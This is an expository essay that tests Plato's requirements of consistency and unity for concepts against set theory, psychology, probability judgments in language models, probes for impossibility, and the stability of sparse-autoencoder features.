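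Later logicians avoided the contradiction by letting a concept pick out a set only from within a set they had already admitted. Nobody has found a contradiction in the standard theory that resulted. But Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no mechanical procedure can tell, for every description in basic logic, whether it is consistent. A search through all the possible proofs will eventually find a contradiction if there is one, but it may never end if there isn't. Plato thought it takes expertise to know what combines with what, and these results show that no fixed method is enough for every case.

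### Coherence as a condition for existence

In *Philosophy of Mathematics: Structure and Ontology* (1997), the American philosopher Stewart Shapiro argues that mathematics is about structures, such as the pattern of a first number, a next one, and so on without end. On his view, if a description of a structure is coherent, the structure exists, even if no objects are arranged that way. This is close to Balaguer's claim that every abstract object that could exist does exist.

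For Shapiro, a "coherent" description has to be more than one from which nobody can derive a contradiction. His descriptions use second-order logic, in which one can make claims about all properties as well as all objects. In this logic, the usual axioms of arithmetic describe only one structure. Gödel's work implies that, whatever sound rules of proof one adopts, some sentence is true in that structure but can't be proved from the axioms. If someone adds the denial of this sentence to the axioms, the rules won't yield a contradiction, because deriving one would amount to proving the sentence. But no structure fits the new description, since the denial is false in the only structure that fits the old axioms.

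Mathematicians normally call a description satisfiable if some set fits it. Shapiro can't define coherence this way, because on his view the structure of sets exists only if set theory is coherent, so the definition would be circular. He treats satisfiability as a useful model of coherence and leaves coherence itself primitive, meaning that he doesn't define it in terms of anything more basic. As a result, someone who doubts whether a powerful theory is coherent has no independent way to check. Most mathematicians are confident that set theory is coherent, but Frege was also confident in his own system, which turned out to be inconsistent.

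Shapiro's condition also covers only the part of Plato's distinction that concerns consistency. Even a pointless, gerrymandered description is coherent in Shapiro's sense if a structure could fit it.

### Unity in psychology

Psychologists use "coherence" for something much closer to unity. In *Conceptual Coherence*, Osta-Vélez and Gärdenfors (2024) describe it as how much people perceive a concept's properties as belonging together. They report strong evidence that people find natural concepts such as "cat" more coherent than artificial ones such as "bike". Concepts that people make up for an occasion, such as "things to save from a fire", seem even less coherent.

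One explanation is that the members of a coherent concept are similar, but that explanation must also specify which similarities count. In *The Role of Theories in Conceptual Coherence* (1985), Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin argued that a person's theories determine which ones do. For example, gills, fins and a streamlined body seem to belong together because people have a rough theory of how fish swim that causally connects these features.

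Osta-Vélez and Gärdenfors raise three objections to this approach. Theories consist of propositions, which consist of concepts, so explaining concepts by theories may be circular. It is also unclear where people's theories come from. And several theories can fit the same observations, so the account doesn't explain why people end up with one set of biological categories and not another.

They propose instead that a concept seems coherent when its members' properties vary together. Birds differ a lot in the shape of their beaks and in what they eat, but the two go together, so knowing one helps to predict the other. To measure this they borrow from principal component analysis, a statistical method that replaces many measurements with a few summary numbers. The simplest case has two properties on comparable scales. If the correlation between them is $\rho$, the best single summary captures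 this share of the total variation:

$$\frac{1+|\rho|}{2}.$$

If the two measurements are uncorrelated, the summary captures half of their variation, no better than keeping just one of them. If their correlation is 0.9, it captures 95 per cent. Simplifying a more coherent concept therefore loses less information.

This measure fits "bird", but it can't capture everything Plato wanted. Suppose someone tosses a coin for each bird and forms a concept from the ones that come up heads. With enough birds, beak shape and diet will be just as strongly correlated in this group as among birds in general, so the concept will score about as well as "bird". "Barbarian" would probably also score well, since traits such as height and weight vary together among non-Greeks much as they do among all humans. A high score shows that a concept's members follow a pattern, but the pattern may belong to some larger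 kind. Plato objected that the boundary of "barbarian" was in the wrong place, and correlations among the members of a concept can't show whether its boundary is in the right place.

### Whether unity depends on the thinker

Murphy and Medin's account seems to make unity relative to the thinker, because people with different theories find different concepts unified. Someone who believes that everything shaped like a fish breathes like a fish will group tuna with whales, but someone who knows that whales have lungs won't. Many Greeks had a theory behind "barbarian" too, since they believed non-Greeks were mentally inferior.

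A Platonist can reply that a person's theory explains why a concept seems unified to them, but doesn't show that it is unified. Someone who expects whales to have gills because tuna do is wrong, even if the expectation fits their theory. Plato makes a similar point. After Young Socrates has divided animals into humans and beasts, the Stranger remarks that a crane, if it can think, might proudly set cranes apart and call all other animals, including people, "beasts". The crane would find its concept as natural as Young Socrates finds his. Proios takes the passage to mean that both divisions come from a flattering prejudice about one's own kind.

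Some of the theories also wouldn't justify treating barbarians as one people even if they were true. Proios describes an ancient belief that climate shapes character, and quotes Aristotle, who thought that northern Europeans had plenty of spirit but lacked intelligence, that Asians had intelligence but lacked spirit, and that Greeks had both. On this theory, the barbarians were two peoples with opposite faults.

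The reply is less convincing when people hold different theories that are all true. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, biologists can group organisms into species by ancestry, or group worms, fungi and some bacteria together because they all feed on decomposing matter. Neither grouping is mistaken, and which one is more useful depends on what a biologist wants to know.

Plato can allow more than one correct way to divide the same kind. The Stranger divides expertise into productive and acquisitive kinds in the *Sophist*, but into practical and theoretical kinds in the *Statesman*. According to *Plato's Method of Division*, people may divide a kind differently in different contexts, provided that each cut follows a natural joint. What a butcher wants to cook determines which joints of a carcass to cut, but not where they are. On this view, our purposes likewise affect which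 unified concepts we use, but do not make those concepts unified.

A Platonist still has to say what a joint is. *Plato's Method of Division* suggests that the members of a kind share a capacity or power. This fits the organisms that feed on decomposing matter, and it explains why "barbarian" doesn't pick out a kind, because being unable to speak Greek is the lack of a capacity. But arbitrary capacities are as easy to construct as arbitrary properties. Birds and locksmiths share the capacity to either fly or pick a lock, so the Platonist needs a reason to count some capacities and not others.

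## Why a learned representation is not consistent or inconsistent in Plato's sense

Plato's consistency requirement, which looked like the easier of his two to apply, doesn't apply to an activation vector, because the vector only marks a position and contains no claims that could conflict. Geometry can rule out a round square because the definitions of "round" and "square" do contain such claims.

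### A vector that passes both tests

Suppose a network has learned to recognise shapes and has two units in its middle layer. A researcher reads "square" along the direction (1, 0) and "round" along the direction (0, 1), and counts a property as present if the score along its direction is above 0.5. A typical square produces the vector (1, 0), so it scores 1 for "square" and 0 for "round". A typical circle scores the other way round. The vector of length 1 halfway between them is

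$$v = \left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}},\ \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx (0.71,\ 0.71).$$

It scores 0.71 on both and so passes both tests, though no figure is both round and square.

A probe with a cut-off accepts every vector on one side of a flat boundary. The regions that two such probes accept always overlap unless the probes' directions are exactly opposite, so the directions don't need to be at right angles. If we read concepts in this way, almost any two of them can be combined, even if nothing in the world could fall under both.

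Other ways of combining vectors give different answers. Otsuka describes a proposal for "not" that removes from one vector the part that lies along another, so that "rock, not band" keeps the geological meaning of "rock" and loses the musical one. Under this rule, "square but not square" gives (0, 0), so an outright contradiction does produce a distinctive result. "Square but not round", however, gives (1, 0), the vector for "square", because the rule treats roundness as irrelevant to squareness rather than incompatible with it.

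These operations resemble quantum logic, in which a concept can be a whole line through the origin, and joining two concepts with "and" gives their intersection. Two different lines through the origin share only the origin, so "round and square" is contradictory. But "furry and winged" is also contradictory if each is a single line, even though bats are both. Nearly every combination is therefore contradictory when concepts are lines, whereas nearly every combination is allowed when they are defined by cut-offs. Neither result depends on the geometry of figures.

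### Degrees, cut-offs and regions without data

Membership in a learned concept is usually a matter of degree, whereas a contradiction needs exact conditions. A score of 0.71 for "square" means only that an input is rather like the squares the network has learned from. A bathroom tile with heavily rounded corners is rather like both a square and a circle, so the vector (0.71, 0.71) might represent it quite well. The vector seems contradictory only if someone reads it as "perfectly square and perfectly round".

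The researcher has to choose a cut-off to turn degrees into a yes or no, and this choice can decide whether any vector counts as both round and square. Suppose every vector has length 1, so that the squares of its two scores add up to 1. If both scores are above some cut-off $t$, then $2t^2 < 1$, so $t$ must be below about 0.71. In the same network, some vectors count as both round and square with a cut-off of 0.5, but none do with a cut-off of 0.8.

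A network that gives answers applies its own cut-off, which may not match the divisions in its activations. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a small language model that judged 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises. Half the conclusions were valid, and the researchers had made the other half invalid with a single change of meaning. A linear probe on the model's eighteenth layer, trained only on arguments with other logical structures, ranked a randomly chosen valid conclusion above a randomly chosen invalid one 96 per cent of the time. This measure needs no cut-off. The model lost the distinction in the last step, when it turned its internal state into an answer.

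Training also does little to settle what happens in regions that no example reaches. It adjusts a network $f$ to reduce an average penalty over the training examples,

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big),$$

where $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ is the right answer and $\ell$ measures the error. Every term in the sum belongs to an example. If the examples are pictures of possible figures and none of them produces a vector near (0.71, 0.71), then the penalty stays the same whatever the later layers would do with such a vector.

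Real data are thought to fill only a thin part of the available space, because many combinations of features never occur together. Otsuka calls this the manifold hypothesis. A region of the space can be empty because the things that would belong there are impossible, or just because nobody photographed them. If the training pictures include no striped triangles, the network gets no more information about striped triangles than about round squares. Consistency depends on what could exist, but the examples include only things that do exist. Language models are a partial exception, because people write about impossible things such as round squares.

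A defender of Plato's test could object that concepts apply to figures, not vectors, so we should ask whether any figure produces a vector that both probes classify as positive. The objection is good because some vectors don't correspond to any input. In the toy network for animals, no combination of fur, feathers and wings produces (0, 4), since wings raise both numbers. Similarly, if no figure produces a vector that both probes classify as positive, nothing could fall under "round and square" as the network applies it, which is the right result.

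However, the result would be right only by luck. With high enough cut-offs, a network could rule out "furry and winged" in the same way, although bats are both. If a figure does pass both tests, it is an ordinary possible figure, such as the rounded tile, and the network has given it at least one wrong label. That mistake about a figure wouldn't make the network's concept of a square or of a circle inconsistent.

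### Judgments that break the rules of probability

Inconsistency can return when a system uses its representations to make claims. The standard example is the Linda problem, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983. In the wording given in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and as a philosophy student she cared deeply about discrimination. People are asked whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many choose the second, but it can't be more likely than the first, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

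If $A$ is "Linda is a bank teller" and $B$ is "Linda is active in the feminist movement", then

$$P(A) = P(A \text{ and } B) + P(A \text{ and not } B).$$

Suppose a system gives $A$ (Linda is a bank teller) a probability of 0.2 and "$A$ and $B$" (she is a bank teller and a feminist) a probability of 0.3. The probability that she is a bank teller but not a feminist would then have to be −0.1, but probabilities can't be negative. If the system bet at these odds, it would also lose at least 10p whatever the truth about Linda. It would sell a £1 bet on $A$ for 20p and buy a £1 bet on "$A$ and $B$" for 30p, which leaves it 10p down. If Linda is a feminist bank teller, it wins £1 and pays out £1. If she is a bank teller but not a feminist, it pays out £1 and wins nothing. If she isn't a bank teller, neither bet pays.

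A thing can resemble a combination of two concepts more than it resembles either one. The vector $v$ scores 0.71 for "square" and 0.71 for "round", but it scores 1 along the direction halfway between them, which a researcher might well label "round and square". The probability of "$A$ and $B$" can't exceed the probability of $A$, so a system that used similarity as a measure of probability would sometimes wrongly rate "$A$ and $B$" above $A$.

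*Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* (2026) points out that no Bayesian model, in which a single set of probabilities covers all the questions, can reproduce the Linda result. A model of human judgment that represents a state of mind as a vector can, because answering one question moves the vector before the next. Suppose the chance of a "yes" is the squared cosine of the angle between the current vector and the answer's direction. If "bank teller" lies 80° from Linda's vector, its probability is about 0.03. If "feminist" lies halfway, at 40°, then a "yes" to "feminist" followed by a "yes" to "bank teller" has a probability of 0.59 × 0.59, or about 0.34. Storing information in vectors therefore does not in itself prevent this kind of incoherence.

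Language models do make such errors. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) found that the models of the time often broke the rules of probability, in much the same ways as people. Results for more recent systems are mixed. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a model that returns choices and probabilities for other software to use. Jev chose correctly in all 500 responses to a well-known problem of the Linda type, but wrongly in all 500 responses to an adapted version with the same logical structure, with an average confidence of about 95 per cent. Each set of 500 only repeats one question in two answer orders, so a further test, with 15,000 responses to 30 different problems, is better evidence. Jev broke the rule in 54 per cent of those responses, and its accuracy varied greatly with the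 wording and the order of the answers.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven language models on a more demanding rule. In one item, several sources of unknown reliability report on whether a textile plant will close. A model had to estimate the chance of closure, the chance that a certain newspaper is careful, and the chance of closure if the newspaper is careful and if it is careless. Each question went to the model separately, so it couldn't adjust one answer to fit another. The correct answers fit together like this:

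$$0.258 \times 0.114 + 0.742 \times 0.374 = 0.307.$$

For the two most coherent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct answer differed from the one implied by their other answers by less than 2 percentage points on average. The other models had larger gaps, and Potash asked some questions in three wordings to find out why. GLM 5.3's gaps mostly varied around zero as the wording changed, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's persisted and were typically equivalent to about 7 percentage points near a probability of 50%. The direction of the gaps also differed between models. On claims made up of several parts, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro tended to give higher probabilities than their other answers implied, and Gemini tended to give lower ones. In every model, larger gaps went with larger errors against the true probability, so incoherence was a useful sign of error even when the right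 answer was unknown.

Researchers can therefore measure probabilistic coherence in a working system, but it is a weaker requirement than Plato's. A system could give a figure a 50 per cent chance of being square, a 60 per cent chance of being round and a 30 per cent chance of being both. These probabilities are coherent, and leave a 20 per cent chance that the figure is neither. They are incoherent only if we add that nothing round is square, which is a fact of geometry and doesn't follow from the rules for combining probabilities.

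### How language models represent impossibility

A network might directly represent the difference between possible and impossible things. *Shades of Zero* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) uses 70 sets of short descriptions to study this difference in people and language models. In one set, someone bakes a cake inside an oven (probable), an air fryer (improbable), a freezer (impossible) or a sigh (inconceivable). The impossible events mostly break physical laws, and the inconceivable ones put an abstract thing where only a physical one would make sense.

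Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, used these descriptions to look for the categories inside 11 language models. For each pair of categories, such as probable and impossible, they took matched sentences and subtracted the activation vector for one from the vector for the other. The average of these differences,

$$\bar{v} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(r_i^{+} - r_i^{-}\right),$$

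is a direction that should run from one category to the other. They then took matched pairs from three other collections and checked whether the sentence from the first category scored higher along $\bar{v}$.

In the models with at least two billion parameters, this method did at least as well as using the probability the model gave to each sentence. It also worked on pairs like "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", which contain the same words in a different order. Results for the smaller models were mixed. Inconceivable sentences became distinguishable from the rest earliest in training, and improbable sentences became distinguishable from impossible ones last.

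Lepori and colleagues also used the directions to predict how many people would call an event possible. For one model, Gemma-2-9B, they compared these predictions with ones based on sentence probability.

| Someone is about to... | Predicted from the directions | Predicted from sentence probability | People who said "possible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 99% | 70% | 100% |
| clean a cloud | 9% | 57% | 5% |
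| stay awake for 5 days | 67% | 63% | 53% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 25% | 60% | 5% |

These are selected examples, but across three sets of human answers the directions gave better predictions than sentence probability did. Some evidence suggests that the directions also affect what a model writes. Gemma-2-2B normally completes "Someone fed the child with a" with "spoon". When the researchers pushed its activations towards "impossible", the completions included "new song", and when they pushed them towards "inconceivable", the completions included "smile". The effect was uneven, and the main measure of success was that the completions became less probable under the unaltered model, which many kinds of disturbance might cause.

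This is good evidence that language models encode something about which events could happen, but it doesn't show that they distinguish inconsistent concepts from consistent ones. Baking a cake in a freezer breaks a law of physics, and baking one in a sigh confuses categories, but neither is a contradiction like a round square. The direction between impossible and inconceivable also correlated with how easily people could picture a sentence, and a figure with a thousand equal sides is hard to picture but consistent. Finally, choosing the higher-scoring sentence of a pair requires no boundary between the possible and the impossible, and the researchers had to fit such a boundary to people's answers in order to predict them.

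In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) tested Gemma 3 4B on 85 statements, in 17 families, that came closer to Plato's examples. One described a figure that is both a perfect square and a perfect circle, and Lee paired it with the coherent "A square is drawn inside a circle." The model had to classify each statement as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined. It was right 55.3 per cent of the time and called 58 statements paradoxes, including half of the plain contradictions. A linear probe separated coherent statements from the others better than the model's answers did. On families it hadn't trained on, the probe's accuracy, averaged over the two groups, was 79 per cent, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Probes that used only length or wording scored at most 54 per cent.

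However, Lee wrote all the coherent statements as controls. The others included the ship of Theseus, but it is possible to replace a ship's planks one by one. The probe may have learned to tell philosophical puzzles from ordinary statements. Lee doesn't claim that the model has a single concept of impossibility, and the study couldn't establish that with 17 families from one small model.

Even a reliable direction for "impossible" wouldn't make the concepts of a square and a circle inconsistent with each other. It would help the model judge that nothing is both, but how well a model judges depends on how it is run as well as on what it has stored. In *Same Formulas, Different Semantics*, Andrieu and Sileo (2026) gave five models problems about necessity and possibility under stated rules, some of which make "whatever is necessary is true" hold and some of which don't. They paired problems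 that had the same premises and conclusion but different rules, so that the right answers were opposite. When asked for an answer directly, four of the models did worse than a baseline that used only the rules and ignored the argument. But on the same prompts, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 4.4 per cent without its reasoning mode and 88.1 per cent with it.

It makes more sense to ask whether a system's judgments are consistent, under stated conditions and over a stated range of questions, than whether each stored concept is. The same model can follow the rules in one mode and not in the other, which would be odd if consistency belonged to each concept separately. Judgments can also be consistent to a degree, as in Potash's measurements. Frege's case fits this view too, because the contradiction came from what his system implied and not from any one symbol in it.

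### Human prototypes

Much the same may be true of human concepts. According to prototype theory, people classify a thing by how similar it is to a typical member of a category. Otsuka cites the finding that people are slower and less reliable at classifying an eel as a fish than at classifying a trout as one. Distance from a prototype can explain this, but a definition of "fish" can't, since both animals satisfy it equally. If someone's concept of a square were only a prototype, it would be one position among others, and a tile with rounded corners could lie close to both "square" and "circle". Tversky and Kahneman explained the Linda result in a similar way. Linda seems more like a feminist bank teller than like a bank teller, and people judge the probability by the resemblance.

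Experiments by Hu and colleagues suggest that people use more than resemblance and likelihood to classify events. On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated the likelihood of impossible events at 5.0 on average and inconceivable ones at 4.2, with no detectable difference between the two. Yet when they sorted descriptions of the events, they put 63 per cent of the impossible ones and 83 per cent of the inconceivable ones in the intended category, where guessing would give 25 per cent. Hu and colleagues leave open whether inconceivable events differ from impossible ones only in degree or in kind, as a meaningless command differs from one that fails.

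A person who had only prototypes of a square and a circle would have no more reason to reject a round square than the network with two units has. People reject it because they can also define both shapes and work out that no square is round. A language model can take the same steps when it works through a problem in writing, but it may not when asked for an immediate answer.

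## Whether a network contains a definite set of concepts

Plato's other requirement, unity, applies to one concept at a time. To test a network's concepts for unity, we first have to decide which parts of its activity count as separate concepts, and that decision can change the result.

### Neurons with several meanings

The simplest choice is to treat each neuron, which supplies one number in the activation vector, as a separate concept. Suppose a neuron in an image network has a high value for pictures of cat faces and car fronts. If that neuron were a single concept, it would be as disunited as Plato's "barbarian". But the network may have separate, unified concepts for cat faces and car fronts, each stored partly in that neuron.

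Researchers originally hoped to use single neurons as the basic units of a network, but that hope faded when they found neurons that respond to several unrelated things (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*).

### Three features in two dimensions

One explanation for such neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write an activation vector $x$ with $n$ numbers as

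$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j f_j,$$

where $f_j$ is the direction of a feature and $a_j$ is its strength, which is never negative. There are many more features than dimensions, so $m$ is much larger than $n$, but for any one input most of the strengths are zero.

A small example has three features in two dimensions, each with a direction of length 1 and an angle of 120° between any two:

$$f_{\text{cat}} = (0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad f_{\text{car}} = (0.5,\ -0.87), \qquad f_{\text{text}} = (-1,\ 0).$$

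The first neuron responds equally to a cat face and a car front, with a value of 0.5 for each, but the two have different directions.

To read how strongly a feature is present, we can multiply the activation vector by the feature's direction, number by number, and add up the results. If a picture contains only a cat face, the reading for "cat" is 1, but the readings for "car" and "text" are both −0.5, the cosine of 120°, instead of 0. This error is called interference. A network can remove it here by setting every negative reading to 0, a standard operation in neural networks.

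| Picture | Activation vector | Readings for cat, car, text | After the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat face | (0.5, 0.87) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Cat face and car front | (1, 0) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Cat face and a faint car front (strength 0.4) | (0.7, 0.52) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The threshold gives wrong readings when two features are active. If both are at full strength, each reads as half its true value. If the car front is faint, it disappears from the readings, which then look like those for a slightly fainter cat face alone. With all three features at full strength, the vector is the same as for a picture with none of them.

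Superposition therefore works well only if features rarely occur together. If each of the three features appears independently in 1 per cent of pictures, about 1 in 100 of the pictures that contain at least one feature contain more than one. If each appears in half of the pictures, the proportion is 4 in 7.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a network does store features in this way, it has a definite list of them, but the list is hard to find from the activation vectors alone. Researchers try to recover it with sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder takes an activation vector $x$, computes a strength for every entry in its dictionary, and uses the strengths to rebuild the vector:

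$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ sets most of the strengths in $z$ to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one dictionary entry, and $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt vector. Training adjusts all the numbers in $W$ and $b$ to reduce the average of

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1.$$

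The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the strengths multiplied by $\lambda$, which penalises the autoencoder for using many entries at once. As a result, each input activates only a few entries. Researchers then name an entry, such as "cat face", by looking at the inputs that activate it.

The analyst chooses the size of the dictionary, the penalty $\lambda$ and the random seed, which sets the starting values. In a common variant called TopK, the analyst fixes how many entries may be active at once instead of using a penalty.

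These choices affect which features the autoencoder finds. In the example, the picture with a cat face and a car front has the vector (1, 0). A dictionary with the three true directions can rebuild it perfectly using two strengths of 1, for a penalty of $2\lambda$. If the dictionary has room for a fourth entry in the direction (1, 0), a single strength of 1 is enough, and the penalty falls to $\lambda$. The penalty therefore favours an entry for "cat face with car front", although we built the example with only three features.

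The data can also leave open which features a network contains. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that if two features always occur together, an autoencoder can't reliably separate them without further assumptions. If every picture with a cat face also had a car front, equally bright, the vectors would not show that there were two features.

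Korznikov and colleagues tested whether autoencoders find features that are known to exist. They used 3,200 random directions as the features and combined about 20 at a time to make artificial activation vectors of 100 numbers each. They gave each autoencoder a dictionary of the right size. When all the features were equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9 per cent of them. Three other designs recovered almost none, although they captured about two-thirds of the variation in the vectors. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, TopK recovered 43 per cent and the other designs between 7 and 9 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. An autoencoder can therefore capture most of the variation in activations without finding the features that produced them, even when a definite list of those features exists.

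### Features that split and combine

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if there is only one such set (unique), it leaves nothing out (complete), and none of its units can be split into smaller ones (atomic). They doubt that sparse autoencoders find such a set, because the features change with dictionary size.

One kind of change is feature splitting. Leask and colleagues describe an earlier finding in which a small dictionary had one entry for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. A larger dictionary had three entries, for letters, digits and encoded text within base64.

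Larger dictionaries also combine features. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary can have six entries and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger one can have nine entries, one for each combination, and use only "blue square". As with the cat face and the car front, using one entry instead of two lowers the penalty.

Leask and colleagues tested for completeness by moving entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. They used eight autoencoders trained on one layer of the language model GPT-2, with dictionaries from 768 to 98,304 entries. If adding an entry reduced the reconstruction error, the smaller dictionary had been missing information. Of the 1,536 entries in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the dictionary half its size. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and on inputs that activated it, the smaller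 dictionary's error rose about twice as much as the larger one's.

To test whether entries can be broken into simpler parts, they trained another autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 entries. It rewrote each direction as a combination of about four entries from a new dictionary of 2,304. The entry for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into parts such as science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. A language model that saw only the descriptions of the parts picked the original entry from five candidates 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

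This is good evidence that many entries have something in common, but weaker evidence that they are only combinations. The new dictionary accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation in the directions. A composite feature can also be unified, since all blue squares share a colour and a shape. The results do count against the idea that larger dictionaries get closer to one correct list.

### Features that change with the random seed

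The seed affects which features an autoencoder learns, even when the dictionary size stays the same. Two autoencoders may list the same features in a different order, so Paulo and Belrose first paired the entries of the two dictionaries one to one, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. They counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner whether paired by incoming directions, in $W_{\text{enc}}$, or by outgoing directions, in $W_{\text{dec}}$, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

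Two autoencoders trained on the small language model Pythia-160M, each with about 33,000 entries, shared 42 per cent of their features, compared with 30 per cent for the much larger dictionary. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine runs, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical run appeared in none of the others. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it. Autoencoders trained with the penalty $\lambda$ shared more of their features than TopK autoencoders did.

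Some of the features that didn't recur weren't noise. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Its closest match in another run responded to single characters or short strings of characters inside longer words.

Gerasimov and colleagues found more agreement when they trained 96 TopK autoencoders on a layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature had a 75 per cent chance of reappearing in another run. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable features were active less often, and their automatic descriptions mentioned word fragments far more often than those of the stable features.

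The two results are closer than they look, because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the outgoing directions, and the stricter rule can greatly reduce the number of matches. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, applied both rules to autoencoders trained on images of handwritten digits. In one set-up, 48 per cent of features had a close match by their outgoing directions, but under 2 per cent had a match under the stricter rule. Any percentage of "shared features" therefore depends on how the researchers define a match.

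Analysts can also raise agreement between runs by changing how they train the autoencoders. Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on large weights when training autoencoders for the language model Pythia-70M. The proportion of active features that three runs shared rose from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent. But in the set-up they studied most closely, the penalty left only 1,699 of 16,384 features active, so the number of shared features rose much less than the proportion did. They suspect that the penalty helped mainly by reducing the dictionary of features to a more suitable size.

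More data helps too, but it may not be enough. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders for the model Gemma-2-2B that were trained on less data with one designed for 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words). With 5 million tokens, the reconstructions were nearly as good, but only 2 per cent of the features matched closely. With 50 million, 29 per cent did. The paper also proves that dictionaries trained on different amounts of data will eventually agree under certain conditions, one of which is that all the best solutions contain the same features, apart from their order. The proof therefore assumes that the data and the training objective single out one set of features, so it can't show that a network has a definite set.

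*PhysSAE* (2026), which applies autoencoders to networks that solve physics equations, gives a reason to doubt this assumption. When a dictionary has more entries than the space has dimensions, infinitely many dictionaries can do equally well on reconstruction and sparsity.

### Features in untrained networks

A feature with a clear description can come from the text rather than from anything the network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. They then had a language model describe a sample of the features, based on text that activated each one, and tested whether each description could predict where else the feature would be active.

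In many settings, the scores for trained and random networks were similar, though the gap was wider for the smallest models. In a control, each token received a new random vector every time it appeared, so the same word no longer had a consistent input. The scores then fell to about chance. A network with random weights still processes the same word in much the same way each time, which seems to be enough for an autoencoder to find a feature for the word.

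Features in random networks, however, tended to respond to one token or a few, even in later layers, while those in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range. This suggests that the trained networks' features were more abstract. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score for clear descriptions doesn't prove that autoencoders have found something a network has learned, not that they never do.

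This affects what we can infer about objectivity from a feature. If a feature for the word "Tuesday" also appears in a random network, it doesn't depend on training. But it reflects the regularities of written English and how the network processes its input, not a concept the network acquired.

### What interventions show

One argument that at least some features are real is that they affect what a network does. When Gerasimov and colleagues removed stable features from the rebuilt activation vectors, the language model's predictions worsened much more than when they removed four times as many unstable ones. They removed more unstable features to compensate for those being active less often.

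Researchers can also push a network's activations along a feature's direction and check whether the output changes as the feature's description predicts. Jedryszek and Crook did this for sampled features that had usable descriptions, with another language model as the judge. The attempts succeeded 6.3 per cent of the time with ordinary autoencoders and 13.0 per cent with the penalty on large weights. The improvement suggests that features which recur more are also better guides to behaviour, but most attempts still failed.

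A more exact test is whether researchers can change one fact without changing others. For example, they replace some of the feature strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The edit succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with ones whose outgoing directions had to stay within about 37° of random starting directions. The restricted autoencoders scored about 0.73 on this test, and the ordinary ones about 0.72. When the directions were random and fixed, the score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62.

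A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the autoencoder has found the network's own units. With tens of thousands of directions available, some combination will usually come close to the change the researchers want. However, even the restricted autoencoders could learn something about the directions, and all but one could learn when each entry should be active. The score dropped when the directions were random and fixed, which is some evidence that learning them helps.

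### Which features are independent of the method

Agreement between runs is good evidence that a feature doesn't depend on the seed, but it can't rule out the influence of choices that all the runs share. If the penalty favours an entry for "blue square", every run may produce one. A feature that is independent of the method should also appear when the penalty and the size of the dictionary are changed. If the network learned the feature, the feature should be missing from a network with random weights. If the network uses the feature, interventions on it should work better than interventions on random directions.

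Some features probably meet most of these conditions. Leask and colleagues found many entries with close counterparts in dictionaries of different sizes, including one pair with a similarity of 0.99, and Gerasimov and colleagues found many that reappeared in nearly every run. But the two studies tested different conditions, and neither tested a single feature against all of them. Even a feature that met them all would be independent only of the choices researchers had varied, and every autoencoder described here assumes that features are straight directions and that few are active at once.

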